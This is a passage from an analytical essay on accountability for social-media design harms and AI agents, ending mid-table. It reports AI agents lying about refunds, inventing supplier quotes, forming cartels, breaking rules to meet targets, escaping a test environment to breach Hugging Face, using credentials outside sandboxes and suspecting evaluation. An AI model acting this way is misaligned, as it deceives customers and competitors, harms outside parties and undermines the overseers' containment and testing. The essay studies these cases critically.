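The claim about warnings was simpler. Neither K.G.M. nor her mother had seen any statement from Instagram about its safety. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme and would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

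The companies blamed K.G.M.'s family relationships and disabilities for the harm, according to Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This is a reasonable point about teenagers in general, and the experiments partly support it. However, California law requires only that the negligence be a substantial factor in the harm, so there can be other causes too. The experiments cannot show whether the negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s case.

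After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content rather than to its platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what she saw there. Meta appealed in July and Google said it would too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A higher court could still reject the distinction between design and content that the verdict is based on.

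### New Mexico and the later cases

One day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Because this was a consumer protection case, the state did not have to prove that a design had made any particular child ill. The state also alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended the accounts of would-be abusers to children. A New Mexico court has also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to *Meta урегулировала второй иск о зависимости подростков от соцсетей*, the Russian trade site Sostav's summary of a Reuters report.

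The states' case against Meta over addictive design went to trial in a federal court in California on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta agreed to settle for up to $18 billion while denying the allegations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the total at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to the court's approval. The $18 billion total comes from Meta's own figures, reported by Scientific American, in which $12.7 billion is certain and Meta will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and make matching payments.

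The guaranteed part of Meta's payment averages $1.27 billion a year. Researchers estimated in 2023 that Instagram alone earned about $4.8 billion a year in advertising from American users under 18. The payment is substantial by comparison, but it will stay the same however long teenagers scroll, so it gives Meta no new reason to change its ranking.

The other terms will give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide the number of likes from them and pay for an independent auditor who can report concerns to the states. Minors can also choose a feed without personalised ranking. Parents can make that feed the default, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

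Most of these terms are constraints, like the minimum level of accuracy for a news feed. During the permitted two hours, software can still rank posts for engagement unless the user or a parent chooses otherwise. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes this criticism and argues that Meta's business is meant to work by holding young people's attention.

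If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the daily limit will fall to one hour. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to reduce its competitive disadvantage in case they do not. A teenager who reaches Instagram's limit can open TikTok, so a platform that acts alone to protect its users may lose some of them without reducing their total screen time by much.

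Individual cases have since ended before a jury decided them. In a case due for trial in August, three companies settled and the plaintiff withdrew her claims against Meta. Meta and Snap then settled claims by two more young women within days of each other, just before opening statements in Los Angeles in early November. Meta paid the two plaintiffs a combined $7 million, according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

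Morris reports about 9,800 pending cases against the four largest companies, including some 2,000 from school districts. If Meta settled each of the other 7,800 for $3.5 million, it would pay about $27 billion. The real figure could be much lower, since companies may pay extra to avoid an early verdict and many claims will be weaker or involve other platforms. Florida rejected the states' settlement as too small and plans to go to trial.

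### European action on addictive design

European regulators can act against a platform without an injured plaintiff. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to their users, including minors. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. If a breach is confirmed, a company can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also been investigating Facebook and Instagram over similar concerns since 2024.

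The same law gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that does not rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta's apps made this choice too hard to keep because they switched users back to the personalised feed. It ordered Meta to preserve the choice for users in the Netherlands. An order like this changes the objective the feed maximises, but only for users who opt out of profiling.

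### Whether any individual lost anything

No executive appears to have lost money, a job or the right to work in the industry because of these cases. Some plaintiffs in the federal litigation tried to hold Zuckerberg personally liable for concealing risks, but a judge dismissed those claims in 2024. Neither the engineers who set ranking weights nor chief executives hold a professional licence that could be revoked.

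Executives did have to answer questions under oath, which is part of accountability as Bovens defines it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the states' trial in August. Meta settled a day later, before Zuckerberg had testified. Both men and Snap's chief executive were also expected to be key witnesses in the Los Angeles trial that the autumn settlements prevented, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

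The K.G.M. verdict came closest to blaming individuals. In California a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. The jury's award of punitive damages therefore implies that someone senior at each company did so, but only the companies have to pay.

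## AI agents told to maximise profit or a score

A large language model is a program trained to produce text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools such as email and a bank account, and letting it take many steps without asking anyone. The software that ranks a social media feed cannot explain why it put an argument about a bus lane above a friend's holiday photos, but a language model can usually explain what price-fixing is and why the law forbids it. In tests, some models have shown in writing that they understood this and have fixed prices anyway.

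### Where an agent's goal comes from

An agent's goal comes from both its training and its instructions. A developer trains the model, first on large amounts of text and later with rewards for answers and actions that people or automatic checks approve of. A deployer then gives it a task in ordinary words, such as "make as much money as you can". The model responds to this instruction in the way its training makes likely, rather than calculating the expected profit of every possible action and choosing the highest.

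An instruction to maximise profit omits honesty, just as the news feed's formula omitted accuracy, but training may already have made the model honest. Two models can therefore behave very differently under the same instruction.

An agent also leaves behind emails, notes and often written reasoning. Investigators can read this reasoning, though it is not always a full or accurate account of why the agent acted.

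### A year of running a vending machine

The best-documented test of a profit instruction comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents running businesses. The failures in its original benchmark were mostly due to incompetence. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived before they had. It could not restock the vending machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced it was closing the business after about 18 simulated days.

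The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

Under the instructions, Andon Labs will judge the model "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a stronger instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. A fair refund adds nothing to the score unless it leads to more sales. A fine that arrived in the fourteenth month would not reduce the score, so a model that aimed only to maximise it would be in much the same position as the broker close to retirement.

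In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They may cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

### Refunds, suppliers and cartels

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of $8,017.59. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. The fan site Claude World, which quotes Andon Labs' account, reports that the model's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to order more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, although it was buying from competitors at the time.

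In the arena, Opus 4.6 recruited its three rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Because the models agreed on prices in writing, this was an ordinary cartel rather than tacit collusion, and a court could treat the emails as evidence of an agreement if this happened in a real market.

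Later models varied in their behaviour and did not always behave better than earlier ones. The balances below are averages over five or six solo runs, and the examples of conduct come from both solo runs and arena games.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about a refund, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, no misconduct reported |
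| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games, invented rival offers, ignored complaints |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

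Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one example from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a lower price. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. On a hypothetical order of 500 sodas, the lie would save $175.

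Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with rivals in the arena, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Some of these broken agreements would have helped customers, because prices fall when a cartel breaks up. The number of broken agreements therefore measures how far rivals can trust a model, but not how much it harms the public. Opus 5's offer to sell stock cheaply to rivals if they followed its retail prices is easier to condemn.

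### Whether the models knew it was a simulation

Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* makes the same claim about the models that competed against Opus 5. This is a serious objection to the results, because a person who lies in the board game Diplomacy has done nothing wrong, and the same may be true of a model that treats its suppliers as characters in a game.

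Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. A model that mistakes a real business for a test could harm real people while believing it is playing a game. His reply is a reason to take the conduct seriously, but it is not evidence of how often the same models would lie to a real supplier.

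The newest result shows how suspicion can also distort a score. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including how the benchmark modelled demand for each product, and suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But it also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly, so its low rank is poor evidence of how it would run a business it believed was real.

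AI agents running real businesses have so far been more incompetent than ruthless. When the Wall Street Journal let Claude run a kiosk in its offices in December 2025, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that AI models invented and ran with real money. All 15 had lost money, and together they had made only 12 sales, which gave the agents few opportunities to cheat customers.

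### Training a model to win an audience

In Vending-Bench, the profit goal is only an instruction, and the model stays the same. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) built the goal into training. Language models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and simulated audiences chose between them. Training then made a model more likely to write like the winning versions.

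| What the model was competing for | Gain after training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

To measure deception, El and Zou had another language model check each text against the material it was based on, such as a product description. Such models make mistakes, but this one graded the texts from before and after training in the same way, so a consistent bias would affect both. Populist rhetoric is distinct from deception, since a speech can be populist and entirely true.

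The percentages are relative to the same model's results before training. If 2% of posts contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6% would make it about 5.8%. Most posts would still be accurate, but on a large platform there could be millions more false ones.

Training rewarded these models only for winning the audience's choice, and false claims sometimes won it. Deception rose even when the models were instructed to stay truthful, so a deployer cannot rely on such instructions to undo the effects of training. The experiment used simulated readers, and real customers might punish a seller who had deceived them before. But an advertising platform that trained its text generator on clicks would still create similar pressure to deceive, because customers click long before they discover a lie.

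### Breaking a rule to meet a target

Companies are more likely to give an agent a performance target than to tell it to do whatever it takes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests what happens when such a target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the result and one that only pressures it through a performance measure. For example, the first version might order a delivery agent to report 98% of parcels as on time. The second might tell it only that managers will judge it by that percentage, so if it falsifies the records, it does so without being asked.

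The 12 models tested broke constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most had rates of at least 25%. In an earlier version of the paper, the rates ranged from 1.3%, for Claude Opus 4.5, to 71.4%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The scenarios were designed to create a conflict, so these rates are not estimates of how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work.

Models often judged their own actions unethical when the researchers later showed them the record, so a lack of knowledge does not explain those violations. The models did not act on that judgement while they had a target to meet. Wells Fargo's employees also knew that customers had not asked for the accounts, but unlike the agents, they had jobs to lose.

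### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents pursuing a test score broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such tasks. It relied on a closed environment to contain them, but the containment failed. DeBardeleben recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which the agents took over several days without a person directing each one.

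The agents were still working on the test, and DeBardeleben describes them as seeking solutions to it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a slightly different account in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, the agents' goal was the score and did not include the security of an outside company.

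DeBardeleben objects to the common description of the model as "rogue", because the agents were still pursuing their objective. The word also suggests that a better-behaved model is all that is needed, and it draws attention away from the people who chose the task, loosened the refusals and trusted the containment.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research published reports on the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

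Senator Josh Hawley opened an official inquiry into the attack in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was conducting a wider investigation of AI companies. But that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

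OpenAI had trained the models, written the task and run the test, so there was little doubt about which company should answer for what happened. It explained its conduct to outsiders who could question it, which meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability. But it imposed most of the consequences on itself. Pausing some of its training for two weeks may have cost OpenAI more than a modest fine would have, but OpenAI decided how long the pause would last. It does not appear to have been penalised or to have paid Hugging Face anything.

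### Whether better training is enough

One could object that these results come from badly trained models, which developers will fix. The best evidence for this view comes from Vending-Bench. GPT-6 Astra had the same goal as the other models, never lied and made more money than any of them. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had a stake in the comparison, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real.

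Telling a capable model to maximise profit does not force it to cheat, and honesty does not necessarily reduce profit. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that its longer reasoning made it compress its memory more than twice as often, which may explain some of the difference in earnings.

Training has also produced large improvements in other tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened closed environment, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

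Good conduct does not reliably carry over from one model to the next. By May 2026, Opus 4.8 had dropped most of the earlier Claude models' misconduct, and only price-fixing remained. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the newer Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations and had lied to a supplier about a competing offer. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, although Astra, from the same generation, was honest.

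A deployer could easily prefer Sol, because a simulated year costs about $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra. These fees cut Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381, and on a less profitable machine the lead might disappear. A deployer cannot tell from the prices which of the two invents quotes.

Tests can also miss the problem. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs published the results on cartels and invented offers. Both findings could be right, because the tests used different settings. Small samples can miss deception too, since a model that lies in one run out of five has about a 26% chance of completing six runs without lying.

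Good test results are also harder to trust when a model suspects it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it believes the customer is real. Better training is worthwhile and has probably prevented more harm than any lawsuit against an agent's owner, but someone still has to check each new model in the setting where it will work, and limit what it can do in case the check was wrong.

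### Developer, deployer and user

Suppose a shop owner connects an agent to her email and tells it to cut costs, and the agent gets $175 off an order by inventing a quote from the supplier's rival. The supplier would complain to the shop, because the agent wrote in the shop's name and the shop kept the money. The owner may never have read the email, but she set the goal, let the agent negotiate, and could have required it to get her approval before making claims about other suppliers' prices. DeBardeleben writes that "the deployer owns the deployment" and that the model is a component within it. California already bars defendants from pleading that an AI caused the harm by itself.

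The developer is responsible for the model's training, which the shop owner does not control. Given the same Vending-Bench goal, one model lied and another did not because they were trained differently. How much blame the developer deserves depends on what it knew and whether it warned its customers. Once Andon Labs has published a model's false quotes, the developer can hardly claim that later ones were unforeseeable. Neither can a large company that read the same results before choosing the model, but a small shop might reasonably say that it had never heard of them.

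These roles can overlap. A company that buys a model and trains it further on its own sales figures takes on part of the developer's role. If the model then starts to deceive customers, as El and Zou's did, the company could not excuse itself by saying it had told the model to be truthful.

A user may be an employee who gives the agent a task or a customer who deals with it. An employee who types "get the price below a dollar, whatever it takes" has changed the agent's goal and shares responsibility for what follows. A customer who asks for a refund does not control the agent's goal, training or tools, and is more likely to be the victim. To prove that the agent refused the refund on purpose, the customer would need its notes and reasoning, and the deployer usually decides how long to keep them.

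## Whether anyone is responsible for what an algorithm does

If an agent saves a shop $175 by inventing a quote, the owner who set its goal and kept the money is an obvious person to ask about it. Other harms have no such obvious person. Suppose two investment firms, Alder and Birch, each train a program to make as much money as possible from trading. The firms have never been in contact, and nobody at either wants to collude. Like the simulated traders, the programs learn to hold back and punish each other for trading aggressively, and other investors lose money.

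Philosophers call it a **responsibility gap** when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held morally responsible. Some think that learning software makes such gaps unavoidable. Others think that someone is always responsible, or that too many people are, and a few would welcome some of the gaps. Alder and Birch are a hard case for all these views because nobody at either firm lied, broke a rule or ignored a warning.

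### Barriers older than machine learning

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), when programmers still wrote most software line by line. The first is "many hands", meaning that dozens of people may work on a program, so each person's part in a failure is small and hard to trace. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which lets programmers feel that nobody in particular has to answer for them. The third is blaming the computer, as when a clerk says the system won't allow a refund and the customer gives up. The fourth is that software companies claim full ownership of their programs while their licences disclaim liability for what the programs do.

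These barriers mostly make responsible people hard to find or easy to excuse, which doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates this with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out how responsible each of them was.

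Ownership without liability is the only barrier that describes Alder and Birch well, since each firm keeps its program's profits and owes the other investors nothing. The programs have no bugs, and a complete record of who built them would not identify a culprit.

### Matthias's argument from control and foresight

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a gap that better records could not close. His argument runs roughly as follows:

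1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator decides what those rules will be.
3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody had enough control or could have foreseen what it would do.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
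5. So for some harmful actions, it would be unfair to blame anyone.

The argument applies to Alder and Birch. Neither firm designed the punishment strategy or could see the other's program, and the strategy appeared only because both programs were learning in the same market. An engineer who read Alder's table of Q-values would find thousands of numbers but nothing that looked like a threat.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts most of this reasoning and adds that teams make most design decisions, so each person has little control. Someone who could in principle switch the system off will often notice the problem too late.

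However, the premise about foresight weakens with time. Before anyone had published simulations of colluding traders, Alder's staff could honestly say the idea had never occurred to them. A firm that trains such a program today can read how the collusion arises and how to test for it. Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning in use, such as a robot pet that adapts to its owner's home. A developer that stops the learning before release can at least test the finished program.

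### Other things that can be missing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in a 2021 paper that people use the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. A culpability gap means there is nobody to blame. A moral accountability gap means the people involved can't explain to others why the system acted as it did, or what part they played. A public accountability gap is the same failure in government, for example when an official can't tell a citizen why software rejected her claim for benefits. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when the people who build or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

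Each problem needs a different remedy. Alder could run the forced-deviation test on its program and explain the results to a regulator, which would greatly improve accountability but would not make anyone guilty. The gap in active responsibility is probably the most harmful of the four in this case. Nobody at Alder checks for collusion because nobody thinks it's part of their job, and a check before launch could have prevented the losses.

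In 2016, John Danaher described a further gap between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. When a machine kills someone, people will want somebody to suffer for it, but the machine can't suffer and its makers may have done nothing wrong. Danaher warned that the public might then pick a scapegoat, though he also saw an opportunity for those who want the law to rely less on retribution. This gap matters more for self-driving cars and weapons than for Alder and Birch, because investors who lose a little money to Alder and Birch and never find out are unlikely to demand revenge.

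### Hilbert's chain of human decisions

Hilbert argues that the chain of responsibility is unbroken in every system that exists today. A learning system needs an objective before it can start to learn, and a person chooses that objective. This holds even for unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data but a researcher still decides what the model should get better at. Hilbert also divides the later decisions into layers. The last column applies these layers to Alder.

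| Layer | What people decide | Alder's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should maximise | Trading profit |
| 1. Training | Its design, data and feedback | To let the program remember the last price |
| 2. Deployment | Where it runs and with what safeguards | Which market it trades in, and its order limits |
| 3. Use | The particular instructions it receives | How much money to trade with today |
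| 4. Oversight | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | To check the profits but not how the program earns them |

People at these layers rarely intend the particular harm that follows. Hilbert compares a developer to a manufacturer of dice, who chooses the number of sides but not how any throw will land. If the same face coming up five times in a row would injure someone, the manufacturer can't claim the injury was unforeseeable, because a fair six-sided die does this about once in every 1,300 sets of five throws. The manufacturer should have changed the design or warned the buyer. On this view, responsibility depends on whether someone should have expected that type of harm, and it increases the more specifically they intended the result.

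This is a good reply to Matthias, whose argument seems to demand too much foresight. The owner of an aggressive dog can be responsible for a bite without having known which visitor it would bite.

Hilbert then asks three questions at each layer. The first is *attribution*, or whether the decision was this party's own and how specific its intention was. The second is *causation*, or whether the decision helped cause the harm, whether that type of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have made it less likely. The third is *apportionment*, or what share each party owes. If nobody can separate the shares, a victim may be able to collect the whole amount from any one of the parties.

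Alder and Birch do badly on all three. Each chose its own objective and design. The danger is now publicly known, and an alternative design exists, because the simulated traders lost their extra profit when they could not remember the previous price. The two firms could split the cost equally.

But the firms owe the other investors compensation only if they had a duty to them in the first place. Traders have no general duty to leave profits for others, and American antitrust law prohibits agreements to collude, which the programs never made. A court could use Hilbert's questions to divide the damages if the law banned this kind of collusion, but they don't show that it is already illegal or that anyone at Alder deserves blame. Matthias never denied that people choose a machine's objective, and it is not wrong to choose profit as that objective.

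Hilbert concedes that current law has four gaps of its own, and suggests a repair for each:

- When several companies contribute to one system, it is hard to prove each one's share. American law on polluted land offers a model, because it lets each polluter limit its bill by proving its own share. A shared fund is another option.
- Victims can't see inside a model to prove which design choice hurt them. Courts could presume that the system was defective when it causes a foreseeable type of harm, and let the company try to prove otherwise.
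- Product law looks for a defect at the time of sale, but some harms appear only after release. Companies could have a continuing duty to watch for them.
- Lawsuits take years. A specialised agency could require approval for the riskiest systems before they reach the market.

He says that the chain would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one not derived from any human input, and that no existing system can do this.

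Hilbert declares that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a leading lawyer for the plaintiffs in his acknowledgements. This is a reason to check his claim that courts are converging on the theory, though not to reject the theory itself. Courts have not converged on it in cases about scam ads, where a judge let investors pursue Meta for helping to write ads but, on the same day, dismissed a claim that its algorithms had spread them.

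### People who knowingly take a risk

Another reply to Matthias is that responsibility does not require control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible and chose to drive anyway. Most people would hold the driver responsible. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible when it kills a civilian, because such deaths are a known risk.

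The example is persuasive partly because driving with a serious risk of seizures is reckless. Every driver knows that even careful driving can kill someone, yet people do not usually blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident. Knowing about a risk is therefore not enough for blame, because the person must also have been wrong to take it. For Alder, whether the risk was wrong to take depends on how likely collusion is and how cheaply the firm could have tested for it.

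The chapter also concedes that a gap remains where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It argues that this may not matter much, since an engineer can often correct a faulty system even if there is nobody to punish. That is true once someone has noticed the fault and wants to correct it, but Alder's engineers might notice that their program is colluding and leave it alone because the collusion is profitable.

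### Too many responsible people

In his 2024 article *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. He defines responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify what she did. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. She need not have done anything wrong.

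His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every precaution but kills a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. He owes them an account of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Carol's program speeds up because it misclassifies a gap in the fog as clear weather, and Dan has fitted tyres with less grip to save fuel. The car skids and crashes, which neither the program nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because a death cannot be divided between them. The same applies to any testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed and had a duty to guard against accidents.

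Kiener admits that victims can't question everybody and that it would be unjust to pick a few people at random. He suggests that someone could step forward and take responsibility, which would make it fair to question that person first.

Alder and Birch clearly satisfy the part about causation, because neither program could have colluded alone. The obligation is less certain. A trader's profit is often someone else's loss, so Alder can't have a duty to prevent all such losses. It might have a duty not to distort the market, and if so, investors could ask the firm to explain itself. The explanation might then reveal a fault, for example that a manager had refused to pay for a test.

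One could object that people want someone to blame as well as answers. Kiener replies that if everyone involved had to answer for their part, it is unclear what blame would add, except where the answers reveal a fault. But an honest explanation from Alder would not give the investors their money back, and it would not be accountability in Bovens's sense unless Alder could face consequences.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

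Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that its designers must still take responsibility. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. If the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what it is to be a parent. People expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't pour the gravy.

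Goetze calls the connection between parent and child moral entanglement. It exists when nobody can say exactly where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Designers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and the reward, and decide when training is complete. They are also usually best placed to anticipate and correct harm. After a harm, they should explain what happened, try to make amends and change the system. In some cases they should give up the work altogether. Goetze suggests this might apply to designers of autonomous weapons.

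This avoids a weakness that Goetze finds in other proposals. Strict liability makes someone pay regardless of fault, but it doesn't settle how others should judge that person. Professional codes for programmers have little force, because a computing association can expel a member but can't stop them from working.

The duty Goetze proposes is at least as hard to enforce. Its strength also depends on how central a role is to someone's identity, so an engineer who cares only about the salary might owe less than a devoted colleague, which seems backwards. The engineers at Alder could explain the collusion and retrain the program, but they could not repay the investors because the profits belong to the firm.

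### Why some gaps might be welcome

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that a responsibility gap can be good in one respect. They imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. An official who wrongly rejects a poor applicant may face sanctions and guilt. If the system makes the same mistake, the applicant is no worse off and no official has done wrong.

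Munch and colleagues also claim that doing wrong is bad for a person even if nobody finds out. A parent learns that her daughter and another girl are in hospital after a fight in which one attacked and the other defended herself. The parent would hope that her daughter was not the attacker, even if the truth could never come out. Danaher had already argued that machines could spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices. Munch and colleagues extend the point to ordinary decisions, including those that would never trouble anyone's conscience.

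One objection is that automation also takes away the credit for good decisions. A possible reply compares two people's records, counting 10 points for a right decision and −10 for a wrong one. Someone who makes two right decisions scores 20, and so does someone who makes three right decisions and one wrong decision motivated by racial prejudice. Most people would rather have the first record, so avoiding a wrong seems to matter more than earning credit.

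Munch and colleagues also assume that the number of mistakes stays the same, which is harder to defend. An official who may have to justify a rejection has a reason to read the file again, and automation removes that reason unless somebody else checks the system. The benefit also goes to the officials, while applicants lose a person they could demand redress from. Munch and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility helps with redress and with preventing errors, and they claim only that a responsibility gap has some benefit. These objections don't refute that claim, but it gives a government little reason to create a gap.

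If human traders at Alder and Birch had formed a cartel, they would have been guilty of a serious offence. They avoid that guilt when programs do the trading, but the other investors lose just as much and don't have the emails that they could have used in court against a human cartel.

### Gaps in the law and the trading computer K1

Lawyers can close a gap in liability without settling who deserves blame. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) distinguish three situations in which current law leaves victims without compensation and propose a different rule for each.

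| Situation | Their example | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| A person delegates a task to an algorithm, which decides wrongly | A trading computer loses a client's money | The person or firm that delegated the task |
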